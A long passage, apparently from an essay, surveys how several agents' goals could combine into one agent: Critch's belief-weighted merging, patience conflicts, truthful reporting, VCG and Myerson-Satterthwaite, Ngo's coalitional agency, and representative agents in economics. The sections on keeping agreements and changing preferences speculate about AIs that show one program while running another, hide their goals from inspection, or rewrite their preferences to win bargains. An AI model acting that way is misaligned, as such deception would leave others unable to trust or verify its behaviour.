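Critch solves this by letting the merged agent use both sets of beliefs. When the members disagree about probabilities, a Pareto-optimal policy still maximises w₁·EU₁ + w₂·EU₂ for some weights, as long as we calculate each member's expected utility with that member's own probabilities.

Suppose the robot will observe the colour of the cake before acting. Alice's expected utility is then her probability of red times what she expects to get after red, plus her probability of green times what she expects to get after green. Bob's has the same form. If we group the terms by colour, the sum that the robot must maximise becomes

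w₁·P₁(red)·EU₁(after red) + w₂·P₂(red)·EU₂(after red)

+ w₁·P₁(green)·EU₁(after green) + w₂·P₂(green)·EU₂(after green)

What the robot does with a red cake affects only the first line, and what it does with a green cake affects only the second. It can therefore maximise each line separately. After seeing red, it should act as if Alice's weight were w₁·P₁(red) and Bob's were w₂·P₂(red). In general:

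new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that the member gave to what the robot observed

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.3. If the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave red, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for Bob. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then has a weighted value of 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, compared with 20 for a split, so she gets it all. If the cake is green, the weights are 0.125 and 0.875, and Bob gets it all. Beforehand, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy and Bob expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, so both prefer it to a guaranteed half.

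A smaller disagreement may not change what the robot does. If Alice gave red 60% and Bob gave it 40%, the weights after red would be 0.6 and 0.4. The whole cake would be worth 18 to the robot and a split would be worth 20, so the robot would split the cake whatever the colour.

No fixed weights can produce the same policy in Critch's original example. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two actions tie, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But then one person never gets more than half the cake, so their expected utility is at most 20 instead of 27.

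After a series of observations, each member's weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the whole series, given what the robot did. If the members have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, so the relative weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. A member who gave zero probability to something that happens loses all weight permanently.

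Critch's rule resembles Bayes' rule, but when one member forecasts better than the others, it gives more weight to that member's interests as well as its predictions. An agent that averaged its members' beliefs once, at the start, would also come to trust that member's predictions more, but would not give its interests more weight. Critch's rule also makes the merger in Dai's example attractive, because the new AI judges each attempt by the beliefs of the AI that would benefit from it. It therefore values each attempt at 2.7 and tries both combinations.

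### One agent or a settled bet?

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the rule to a bet on trivia. Two people may have no practical interest in whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, but if they bet $100 on it, the year matters a great deal to whoever holds the money. The colour of the cake becomes important to the robot for the same reason. A Pareto-optimal policy has in effect already made every bet on the robot's observations that both members would want and the robot could settle.

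Yet the robot can also be modelled as a single agent. We can imagine that a hidden coin toss has decided whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the right one to maximise, or the world works as Bob believes and his is the right one. The starting weights are the coin's probabilities. Critch shows that the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the optimal policies for a problem of this kind, in which the robot is an ordinary expected utility maximiser that learns from its observations which way the coin probably landed. However, the coin is imaginary, and the colour of a cake is not evidence about whose interests are more important.

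In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if utilities may depend on the state of the world as well as the outcome, but then preferences no longer reveal beliefs. Someone who is 90% sure of red makes the same choices as someone who thinks red and green equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens if the cake is red. We could describe Alice and Bob in this second way, give the pair a probability of 50% for red, and add up the adjusted utilities. The result would be Critch's policy. Mongin thought this gave up too much, because without further restrictions "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". When Mongin added assumptions that make beliefs identifiable again, the impossibility largely returned, though only under stronger conditions.

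So the robot is one agent in the sense that it consistently maximises a single quantity, but it does not have a single set of beliefs and a separate set of values. To predict what it does with the cake, an observer would have to know about the bet or attribute to the robot an interest in colour that neither member has. The policy can accommodate further mergers, since Critch's results extend to more members joining one after another, in any order.

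The argument assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, because disagreement is often evidence that the other person knows something. If Bob has looked through the bakery window, Alice should ask what he saw before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for the information, but leaves open how to arrange such a trade.

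A further objection is that settling the members' bets is socially wasteful when the agent knows more than they do. Pitis (2023) makes this point in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* and suggests trying to unify the members' probabilities instead. For example, if the robot already knows that the cake is red, the policy gives the whole cake to Alice, for a total utility of 30, when splitting it would give 40. The objection is strong if the robot's designer is responsible for everyone's welfare, but if Alice and Bob own the robot and want the bet, it is less clear that the designer should overrule them.

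Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule in a small simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). An agent serving two principals moves across a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move fails with probability 0.2.

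In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. By then the second principal's weight, relative to the first's, had fallen to about 0.17 (0.8⁸) of its starting value. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent headed for goal 2.

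Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing principal would expect at each point along the route, using 100 simulations from each point. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward fell sharply once the agent changed course. In the second run, the first principal could tell after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1. The experiment shows the mechanism working in a toy setting where the principals cannot leave, and it also shows when real principals would be most tempted to leave.

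### Different degrees of patience

Members who agree about every probability may still disagree about how much the future matters. Economists usually describe patience with a *discount factor*, the number by which an agent multiplies a benefit's value for each period of waiting. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.5 a year and Bob's is 0.9, and the pair can have something worth 10 to each of them, or wait a year longer for something worth 13 to each. Alice always prefers the sooner option, since 13 × 0.5 = 6.5, and Bob always prefers the later one, since 13 × 0.9 = 11.7. Postponing both options by the same number of years changes neither person's mind. But it does change the sum of their values:

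| | Sooner option | Later option |
|---|---|---|
| The sooner option is available today | 20 | 18.2 |
| The sooner option is five years away | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Five years ahead, the pair plans to wait for the better option, but when the time comes, it takes the sooner one. Alice hardly cares about anything five years away, so the plan mostly reflects Bob's patience. Once the choice is immediate, her impatience counts in full. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv have studied how groups whose members have different discount rates reverse their plans in this way.

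Pitis gives a case in which the reversal never stops. An agent combines two objectives, work and play, and pursues one of them each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. If we add the two objectives, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
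| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the table is the same tomorrow, so the agent plays again. It therefore always plays, which is the worst of the four plans. The two objectives could equally belong to two people who share a household robot.

Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. Suppose the members and the group all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and today's preferences about tomorrow's actions always match tomorrow's preferences. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, that it has defined preferences for any combination of members' preferences, and that every member has some influence. If members' discount factors can differ, the group's reward for an action cannot depend only on the current situation.

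Suppose Alice and Bob discount the future at different rates. Alice may be indifferent between two plans while Bob isn't. Bob's preference then determines the group's, so the group must discount as he does. But the group must discount as Alice does when only she cares about the difference between two plans, and it can't meet both requirements.

The group can avoid this problem by letting its rewards depend on history. In the example, it has to remember that it has already played for a day. Discounted to the first day, playing on the second day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working instead is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent should work. It will do so if it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor every day, much as Critch's robot multiplies weights by probabilities. Pitis's own scheme needs only one additional parameter for each objective.

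Keeping to the plan disadvantages the less patient member. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work is about 0.3% of what it was at the start. A member who accepted the plan has little reason to complain, since this decline follows from how little they cared about the future when they agreed. But when a group serves several generations, people born later had no part in the agreement. Pitis therefore also considers a strategy that gives up some consistency over time for fairness between generations. A group that restarts its count whenever someone new joins treats the newcomer as it treated the founders. However, each restart also restores the impatient members' full weight, so the group may put off the work again.

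## Will members tell the truth and keep the agreement?

Every rule for combining Alice's and Bob's goals needs their utility functions as input. So far, we have assumed that each knows the other's. If they don't, they may have to ask each other, and each may gain by lying.

Suppose Alice and Bob use Nash's rule and each get 0 if they fail to agree. If both are honest, they choose Y, which is worth 6 to Alice and 5 to Bob. But suppose Bob claims that Y is worth only 3.5 to him. According to the reported numbers, a lottery that yields Y with probability t and Z otherwise is worth 6t to Alice and 8 − 4.5t to Bob. The product of these utilities is largest at t = 8/9, so the pair chooses an 8/9 chance of Y and a 1/9 chance of Z. Bob's true expected utility is 8/9 × 5 + 1/9 × 8 = 5.33, more than the 5 he would get by being honest.

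Alice can do the same by claiming that Y is worth 4.5 to her instead of 6. The table shows their true expected utilities, with Alice's first:

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 3.5 for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 6 and 5 | 5.33 and 5.33 |
| Alice reports 4.5 for Y | 6.36 and 4.55 | 5 and 4 |

If both lie, Y appears worse for both than a coin toss between X and Z, so they toss the coin, and both end up worse off than if they had been honest.

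Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, modelled bargaining as a game in which two people dividing several goods choose which utility functions to report. When they divide a single good by Nash's rule, each does best to claim to be as little risk-averse as possible. They then split the good equally, whatever their real attitudes to risk, so the group learns nothing from their reports.

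### Rules that reward honesty

A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever get a better result by misstating their preferences, whatever the others do. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule accepts all possible rankings, doesn't use chance and lets at least three options win, it is strategy-proof only if one member is a dictator. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

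Suppose Alice and Bob submit rankings. The rule strikes out Alice's last choice, then picks whichever remaining option Bob ranks higher. With their actual preferences, the rule selects Y, and neither can gain by lying. But if Bob ranked Y first, X second and Z last, Alice would gain by pretending that Y was her last choice, because the rule would then strike out Y and pick X over Z.

The theorem doesn't rule out majority votes between two options, or rules that use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed how little chance helps. If a strategy-proof rule uses only rankings and never selects an outcome that is worse for someone and better for nobody, it must amount to picking a member at random, with fixed probabilities, and letting that member decide. For Alice and Bob, an even draw of this kind is a coin toss between X and Z, worth 5 and 4,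 although both would prefer Y. Reporting utilities instead of rankings doesn't help either. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a new proof of a theorem by Aanund Hylland, by which picking a dictator at random is still the only strategy-proof rule that satisfies a weak unanimity condition. (This is Arunava Sen, not Amartya Sen.)

We could settle for a weaker kind of honesty, in which telling the truth gives each member the highest expected utility when the others are also honest. A rule with this property is *Bayesian incentive-compatible*. We need only consider rules that ask members to report their preferences, because any equilibrium of any other game can be turned into an honest version with the same result. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain this *revelation principle* in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Members report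 their preferences to a mediator, who works out what each would have done in the original game and carries out the result. Anyone who gained by lying to the mediator could have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the members' original play would not have been an equilibrium.

Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, apply the weaker standard to a problem almost identical to Alice and Bob's. You prefer an Italian restaurant to an English one and the English one to a Chinese one, and your partner's ranking is the reverse. You both know this, but each of you knows only your own value for the English restaurant, on a scale from 0 to 1. If you have equal weights, you should choose the English restaurant when your two values for it add up to more than 1, as Alice's 0.6 and Bob's 0.625 for Y do. Börgers and Postl prove that if those values could lie anywhere between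 0 and 1, no rule that always maximises a weighted sum is incentive-compatible, unless one person has all the weight.

A simple version shows why. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin between X and Z whenever their reported values for Y add up to less than 1, and Bob thinks all values for Alice are equally likely. If his true value for Y is v and he reports r, they choose Y with probability r, so he expects

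r × v + (1 − r) × 0.5

Bob's expected utility is highest if he reports r = 1 when v is above 0.5, and r = 0 when v is below 0.5. His report therefore shows whether he prefers Y to the coin toss, but not by how much.

*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) extends the result to any number of members and options, and allows the members' preferences to be correlated. Unless the rule has a dictator, some member has a positive weight of no more than half the total. That member never loses by reporting the top of the scale for their best option and the bottom for their worst, and doing so sometimes changes the decision in their favour.

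Misreporting also limits what a group can learn about interpersonal comparisons. Suppose Bob's stakes in the decision might be ordinary or ten times as high, but his preferences among lotteries are the same either way. Any report that is best for him in one case is also best in the other. As Börgers and Postl point out, an incentive-compatible rule therefore can't treat the two cases differently if Bob has a single best report. So asking Alice and Bob how much is at stake can't give the group a common unit for their utility functions.

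These results are less discouraging than they sound. In Börgers and Postl's numerical examples, the best incentive-compatible rules lose surprisingly little. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that groups that make many similar decisions can do even better. If the group knows roughly how often Bob should care strongly about a decision, it can limit him to that many strong claims. He then has a reason to save them for the decisions that matter most to him. This works for a superagent that will make many similar choices, but not for two AIs settling one enormous choice.

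### Paying for influence

Members who can pay each other have another option, the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, named after three economists. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities are amounts in dollars. The mechanism has three steps:

1. Each member reports what every option is worth to them.
2. The group chooses the option with the highest total.
3. Each member pays the cost that their participation imposes on the others. This is the most the others could have had without that member, minus what they get from the chosen option.

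If both are honest, Y wins with a total of $11. Without Alice, Bob would have chosen Z and gained $8 instead of $5, so Alice pays $3. Without Bob, Alice would have chosen X and gained $10 instead of $6, so Bob pays $4. Alice's net gain is $3 and Bob's is $1.

If Bob now reports $3.50 for Y, the totals become $10 for X, $9.50 for Y and $8 for Z. X wins, so Bob pays nothing but also gets nothing, and he loses the $1 he would have gained. If he claims instead that Z is worth $12, Z wins, but he has to pay $10 for something worth $8 to him. In general, Bob's gain is

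his true value for the chosen option + Alice's reported value for it − $10

He can't affect the $10, so he wants the group to choose the option with the highest total of his true values and Alice's reported values. Step 2 chooses that option if he reports his values honestly. The same is true for Alice, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because the mechanism assumes that everyone values money in the same simple way, which excludes most of the preferences the theorem allows.

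This assumption is strong because it requires Alice and Bob to have money to transfer and to value it in proportion to its amount. The mechanism also uses money as the common scale instead of finding welfare weights, so the total counts a dollar equally whoever would pay it. This favours a rich member who would hardly miss the dollar.

The $7 in payments must also go to someone other than Alice and Bob, because they would have a reason to lie again if they could get their own payments back. That leaves them with $3 and $1, less than the $5 and $4 they would expect if they tossed a coin between X and Z and paid nothing.

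In a sale, VCG can collect less from the buyer than it pays the owner. Suppose a painting is worth $4 to its owner and $6 to a buyer. The buyer pays $4, the owner's value, and the owner receives $6, the buyer's value, so somebody else must supply the missing $2. *On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2023) discusses fixing a price in advance and letting each side accept or refuse. Neither side then gains by lying, and no subsidy is needed, but at a fixed price of $5, a painting worth $5.50 to its owner and $7 to the buyer stays unsold.

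Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other design avoids the problem. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent, each known only to its owner, and that each could lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. Then no procedure can have all four of these properties:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
- Honesty is each side's best reply to honesty.
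- Nobody expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1, the subsidy would have to average at least 17 cents. Without it, the best possible procedure makes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 25 cents more than the seller does. One way to achieve this is for both to name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. The buyer and seller then miss almost half of the worthwhile trades, but they still get 84% of the possible gains because the missed trades are the least valuable ones. In larger markets the loss can be smaller. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a method by the economist Preston McAfee that loses at most one worthwhile trade, the one with the least to gain.

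The theorem depends on the third property, that nobody expects to lose by taking part. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed efficient procedures that encourage honesty and need no subsidy, but some people who know their own values would rather not take part in them. Members might all agree to sign up before learning their values, but two AIs considering a merger presumably already know what they want. Dai counted deals lost through private information among the drawbacks of trading that a merger avoids. But a merger is itself a deal between parties with private information, so it may fail for the same reason even when both would gain.

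### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo concluded in 2025 that members who can't verify each other's honesty should not try to build an expected utility maximiser. They should agree on an incentive-compatible way of making decisions. Ngo calls this *coalitional agency*. On this view, an agent consists of members that both cooperate and compete, and each member may have members of its own. Ngo compares four forms that a merged agent could take:

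| Form | What Alice and Bob agree on | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | What to do in every situation they can foresee | Can be Pareto optimal | Gives no guidance in new situations |
| Expected utility maximiser | The weights in a sum of their utilities | Satisfies the axioms | Inflexible, and leaves open how they would build it |
| Decision procedure | A method, such as adding up the utilities they report | Flexible, and they can carry it out | They can manipulate it, and its behaviour is hard to summarise |
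| Incentive-compatible procedure | A method that neither gains by cheating | Flexible, and holds up when they act strategically | Hard to design, and its behaviour is hard to summarise |

Ngo's examples of incentive-compatible procedures include giving each member sole control over one type of decision, picking a different member at random to make each decision, and voting whenever there are only two options. These procedures also work for decisions that nobody foresaw, which is why Ngo wants members to bargain over procedures rather than outcomes. Bargaining over outcomes would require them to settle in advance what to do in every possible situation, which real agents can't do. With procedures, they only need to estimate how well each one would serve them, and in principle they could then apply Nash's rule to those estimates. Ngo knew of little work on this, but *Incentive Compatibility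 and the Bargaining Problem* (Myerson, 1977) had applied a generalised Nash solution to the expected utilities that incentive-compatible procedures can achieve.

The proposal also weakens the earlier argument that rational members will merge into an expected utility maximiser. That argument depends on members knowing each other's utility functions and therefore being able to reach any point on the Pareto frontier. If they don't know them, some of those points may be out of reach, and the best available procedure may not maximise any fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

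Ngo's best-known example of an incentive-compatible procedure, "I cut, you choose", isn't strategy-proof, as Brânzei and Miltersen note in *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Alice likes both equally but knows that Bob wants only the chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake by her own measure, instead of the half she would get by cutting it into two pieces she valued equally. That equal cut would be the safe choice if she knew nothing about Bob's tastes. Brânzei and Miltersen prove that, under mild technical conditions, every strategy-proof method for two people that doesn't use chance gives the whole cake to one of them, chosen in advance. Some methods that use chance are approximately fair, and telling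 the truth gives each person the best result on average.

### Markets, auctions and votes

For a more complex agent, Ngo proposes a separate mechanism for each part of a decision. Members would combine their beliefs through a *prediction market*, where they buy shares that pay out if an event happens. A member who thinks an event is more likely than its price implies can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The prices then serve as the group's beliefs. Ngo sees some support for this in Critch's result that members should bet their influence on their predictions.

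Plans are harder to handle this way because somebody has to coordinate all their parts. If proposers rate their own plans and the group follows the one with the highest rating, they have a reason to exaggerate. Ngo suggests an auction, based on a theory of bounded rationality by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer. Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns, so a rational member never bids more than the reward it expects.

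Somebody still has to decide what counts as a reward. A market can't settle this, because no later event shows whose values were correct. Ngo therefore proposes *voting*, and favours a random ballot, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed this for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. It has the defect that Gibbard's theorem predicts, but Ngo expects voters to overcome it by making deals. Alice and Bob could both agree to vote for Y. The table gives their expected utilities, with Alice's first:

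| | Bob votes for Y | Bob votes for Z |
|---|---|---|
| Alice votes for Y | 6 and 5 | 3 and 6.5 |
| Alice votes for X | 8 and 2.5 | 5 and 4 |

Both voters prefer the deal to voting for their favourites, but each gains by breaking it, whatever the other does. This prisoner's dilemma arises because the random ballot is strategy-proof, meaning that voting honestly for one's favourite is always the best choice. The deal therefore needs enforcement. Ngo adds that voters who expect to make deals have a reason to start from extreme positions, to win larger concessions.

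Each mechanism has theory behind it, but nobody has proved that they fit together. Ngo hypothesises that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination, but calls the work vague and tentative. The hypothesis would also need an account of when such a group has goals at all. The group's "goals" would be the results of its votes, and if the procedure gives members control over different decisions, the group may make choices that no single goal explains.

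### Keeping the agreement

Suppose Dai's paperclip AI and staple AI toss a coin, and staples win. If the paperclip AI still controls its resources, it has reason to renege, because even a small chance of winning a war is better for it than a universe of staples. The staple AI can foresee this and may refuse to toss the coin.

Two AIs can prevent the loser of a coin toss from fighting the result by replacing themselves with a new AI before the toss. They negotiate the new AI's design, including the coin toss, and build it together, each checking the other's work. They then transfer all their resources to it and shut down, so neither is there to object when it tosses the coin. The handover is still risky, because an AI that waits for the other to transfer its resources first could keep its own and attack. They could reduce this risk by making the transfer in small, alternating instalments.

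The AIs could also stay separate and inspect each other's source code, with each cooperating only if the other's code will do the same. But an AI can show one program and run another. One suggestion is for each AI to rebuild itself from scratch while the other watches, but that takes the same technology as building a joint successor, so inspection isn't easier. The code may also be impossible to analyse, since no general method can determine what every possible program will do. Two cooperative AIs could address this by choosing programs that are easy to verify.

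Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose goals are not written down as an explicit function. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino doubts that proofs about such "source code" are computationally feasible. Someone who watched a neural network being built would see which numbers went into it, but not necessarily what it would do. Defenders of easy merging reply that more advanced AIs may rewrite themselves with explicit goals, partly to keep those goals from drifting. Even without utility functions, AIs could negotiate over how to train a successor, though checking whether the successor had the agreed values would be harder.

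Ngo thinks merging depends more on whether others can read an agent's goals than on whether the agent maximises expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily because shareholder value is a simple goal. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the rulers' interests stood in for the countries' much messier ones. The danger is that agents with complicated goals, including humans, will feel pressure to simplify them to join a winning coalition. Ngo replies that most existing agents don't want their goals simplified, so they share an interest in limiting this kind of competition.

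There may be nobody outside an agent who can enforce agreements among its parts, or between its earlier and later selves. Ngo's earlier essay *Coalitional agency* speculates that self-trust could take the place of enforcement, because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has less reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This argument is weaker when the earlier self made a bad mistake, because the agent then loses a lot by keeping the commitment.

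### Changing one's preferences before bargaining

Perfect inspection would expose Bob's lie about Y, but he could change himself so that Y really is worth 3.5 to him. An inspector would then find nothing false, and Nash's rule would again give Bob an 8/9 chance of Y and a 1/9 chance of Z. By his original preferences, this is worth 5.33 instead of 5. The new preferences would also guide his later decisions, so the change is worthwhile only if the better bargain outweighs what he loses in those decisions. In Ngo's example, an agent demands more cake on the grounds that it would be very angry without it. This may begin as a bluff, but the agent could then change itself so that it really would get angry.

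One remedy is to base the bargain on the preferences each member had before it had a reason to change them. This would require evidence of those preferences, such as records of how each AI was trained. A very capable AI might also be able to infer another's original goals. Ngo doubts this, because an equally capable AI can put as much effort into hiding them. An AI's behaviour when it was less intelligent is better evidence, but it is hard to tell whether its goals have really changed since then or it has become better at hiding them.

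AIs might instead develop ways to reveal their inner workings only if the other side does the same. In the discussion of Ngo's proposal, one participant compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a false alarm suggested an attack, the spies could report that none was under way. AIs with this ability would not need incentive-compatible procedures to learn each other's current goals, but they would still need to agree on which past changes to those goals should count.

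## Do markets, households and committees behave like one agent?

Markets, families and committees combine several people's preferences, usually without anyone merging their utility functions. Even a shopping trip can show that such a group doesn't choose as one person would.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have $12 to spend on fruit. Alice always buys six apples first and spends the rest on pears, while Bob always buys six pears first and spends the rest on apples.

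| Prices | Alice buys | Bob buys | Total | Cost of the other row's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $2, pears $1 | 6 apples | 3 apples, 6 pears | 9 apples, 6 pears | $21 |
| Apples $1, pears $2 | 6 apples, 3 pears | 6 pears | 6 apples, 9 pears | $21 |

Alice and Bob together spend $24 in both cases. At the first prices they buy 9 apples and 6 pears, although 6 apples and 9 pears would have cost $3 less. A single shopper who always wants more fruit would do this only if they preferred the first basket. At the second prices the pair buys 6 apples and 9 pears, although the other basket would have cost $3 less. No such shopper could make both choices, even though Alice and Bob are each consistent. The pair also buys more apples when apples are more expensive.

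### Adding up demand

In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when a population's total purchases depend only on prices and total income. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace the basic answer back to Giovanni Antonelli in 1886. Moving a dollar from one person to another must leave total purchases unchanged, so everyone, rich or poor, must spend an extra dollar in the same way. Each person's demand then has the form

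demand = fᵢ(prices) + g(prices) × income

People's demands can differ in other ways, but if they would all spend an extra dollar the same way at any given prices, their total demand is what a single utility maximiser would buy. Economists call this imagined consumer a *representative agent*. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition, because at the same prices Alice would spend another dollar on a pear and Bob would spend it on half an apple. According to Chiappori and Ekeland, surveys of household spending provide strong evidence that real populations don't meet it either.

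A looser version lets the total depend on how income is distributed. In one widely used model, each good's share of a household's budget changes in proportion to the logarithm of the household's income. If two households with the same tastes earn $20,000 and $80,000, together they divide their spending among goods as one household earning about $60,600 would. This allows more realistic spending patterns, but the households still need very similar preferences.

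In 1973 Hugo Sonnenschein asked what must be true of total demand if we assume only that each person maximises a utility function. He conjectured that in a large economy almost nothing must be, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu soon proved this for *excess demand*, the amount people want minus the amount they already own. Over any range of prices that stays away from zero and infinity, any smooth function of prices is the excess demand of some population of rational consumers, provided it meets two conditions. Multiplying all prices by the same number must leave it unchanged, and the value of what people want to buy must equal the value of what they want to sell. Debreu needed only as many consumers as there are goods.

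These results show what could happen, but demand in real populations may be more regular. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if everyone has the same tastes and each higher income bracket contains fewer people, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if some individuals would buy more. British and French spending data broadly support the conditions under which this also holds in more varied populations. Jerison (1997) notes in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* that national totals over time rarely contradict the hypothesis of a single consistent consumer, although the data are limited.

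### Which utility functions survive

Macroeconomists usually skip the question of demand and simply assume one agent with a standard utility function. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked whether *any* varied population could justify this. They take a family of utility functions V(x, a), where x is what a person gets and a is a trait such as risk aversion or patience. A representative agent must belong to the same family, and its utility for the average allocation must equal the average of the members' utilities:

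λ₁·V(x₁, a₁) + λ₂·V(x₂, a₂) + … = V(λ₁·x₁ + λ₂·x₂ + …, ā)

The λs are positive weights that add up to 1, and ā is the representative's own trait. The equation must hold for every way of dividing the goods. Jackson and Yariv prove that this is possible only if

V(x, a) = c·x + h(a)

Utility must therefore rise in a straight line with what a person gets, at the same rate for everyone. This rules out nearly every utility function economists use, including all those in which extra wealth matters less to the rich.

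Suppose two people each have utility equal to the square root of their wealth. If one has 16 and the other has nothing, their average utility is 2. If each has 8, it is about 2.83. Average wealth is 8 in both cases, so average utility does not depend on average wealth alone.

The conditions are weaker when everyone shares the same x, such as a public park or a couple's home. The surviving functions then have the form h(a)·f(x) + g(x), so members can differ only in how much weight they put on one common consideration, f. Standard measures of risk aversion still fail. Suppose two people have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that their attitude to gambling a given fraction of their wealth is the same however rich they are. One has a coefficient of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If we average their utilities, the resulting agent has a coefficient of 0.76 when x is 0.01, 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.24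 when x is 100. It has a utility function, but not one of the kind its members have. (Differences in patience cause a similar failure, which makes the group reverse its plans.)

The theorem is less damaging than its title suggests, because for private goods it requires the representative's utility to be right even for divisions the group would never choose. *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* (Eliashberg and Winkler, 1981) considers a business partnership whose partners agree on the probabilities and always divide their income to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If each partner cares only about their own share, the partnership's tolerance for risk is the sum of the partners' tolerances, and each partner's share of an extra dollar is proportional to their own tolerance.

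Suppose Alice's risk tolerance is $10,000 and Bob's is $30,000, whatever their wealth. (A person with tolerance T has the utility function −e^(−x/T).) Someone offers a coin toss that pays $32,000 or loses $16,000. Alice and Bob would each refuse it alone. If Alice takes a quarter of the gamble and Bob takes the rest, both gain, so the partnership accepts it, as would a single agent with a tolerance of $40,000. The weights on their utilities affect only a fixed payment between them, not which gambles they accept. This family of utility functions is on Jackson and Yariv's list of failures, yet an efficient partnership of such people acts as one agent towards outsiders. With most other utility functions, the partnership's attitude to risk depends on the weights, and therefore on who is richer.

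### A representative whom nobody agrees with

A representative agent that predicts a population's purchases perfectly may still be a poor guide to what its members want. Jerison constructs an economy with two consumers who always receive equal incomes. At every combination of prices and total income, the representative agent would buy exactly what the two buy together. If the price of one good doubles, each consumer needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but the representative agent needs only 12% more.

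Suppose a government doubles that price and raises everyone's income by 40%. Both citizens are worse off, but the representative agent's utility rises. The agent's utility function therefore violates the unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem, so it can't be a sum of the citizens' utilities with positive weights.

The example needs two consumers with unusual tastes, who both buy less of one of the goods as they get richer. Jerison proves that, at least for the price changes economists usually study, the gap can't be large if people buy more of every good as their income rises and each receives a fixed share of total income. The gap is also small if the representative agent divides its budget in the same proportions at every income, as in most macroeconomic models. For one common utility function, doubling a price produces a gap of at most about 6%.

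In *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, Jerison (2023) shows that a representative agent can exist even when no measure of social welfare would justify the income distribution. So we can't infer from a population's consistent purchases that anyone has balanced its members' interests.

### One household, one utility function?

Economists long treated a family as a single consumer too. This *unitary model* has two main justifications. Paul Samuelson supposed that family members agree on an index of everyone's utility and maximise it. Gary Becker and Theodore Bergstrom relied on side payments. If the members' utilities can be scaled so that a dollar of private spending always adds the same amount to each, any efficient family maximises their sum. The members then agree about everything except who gets the money. Chiappori and Ekeland find this hard to believe, because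 it implies that parents never disagree about housing, health care or their children's schooling.

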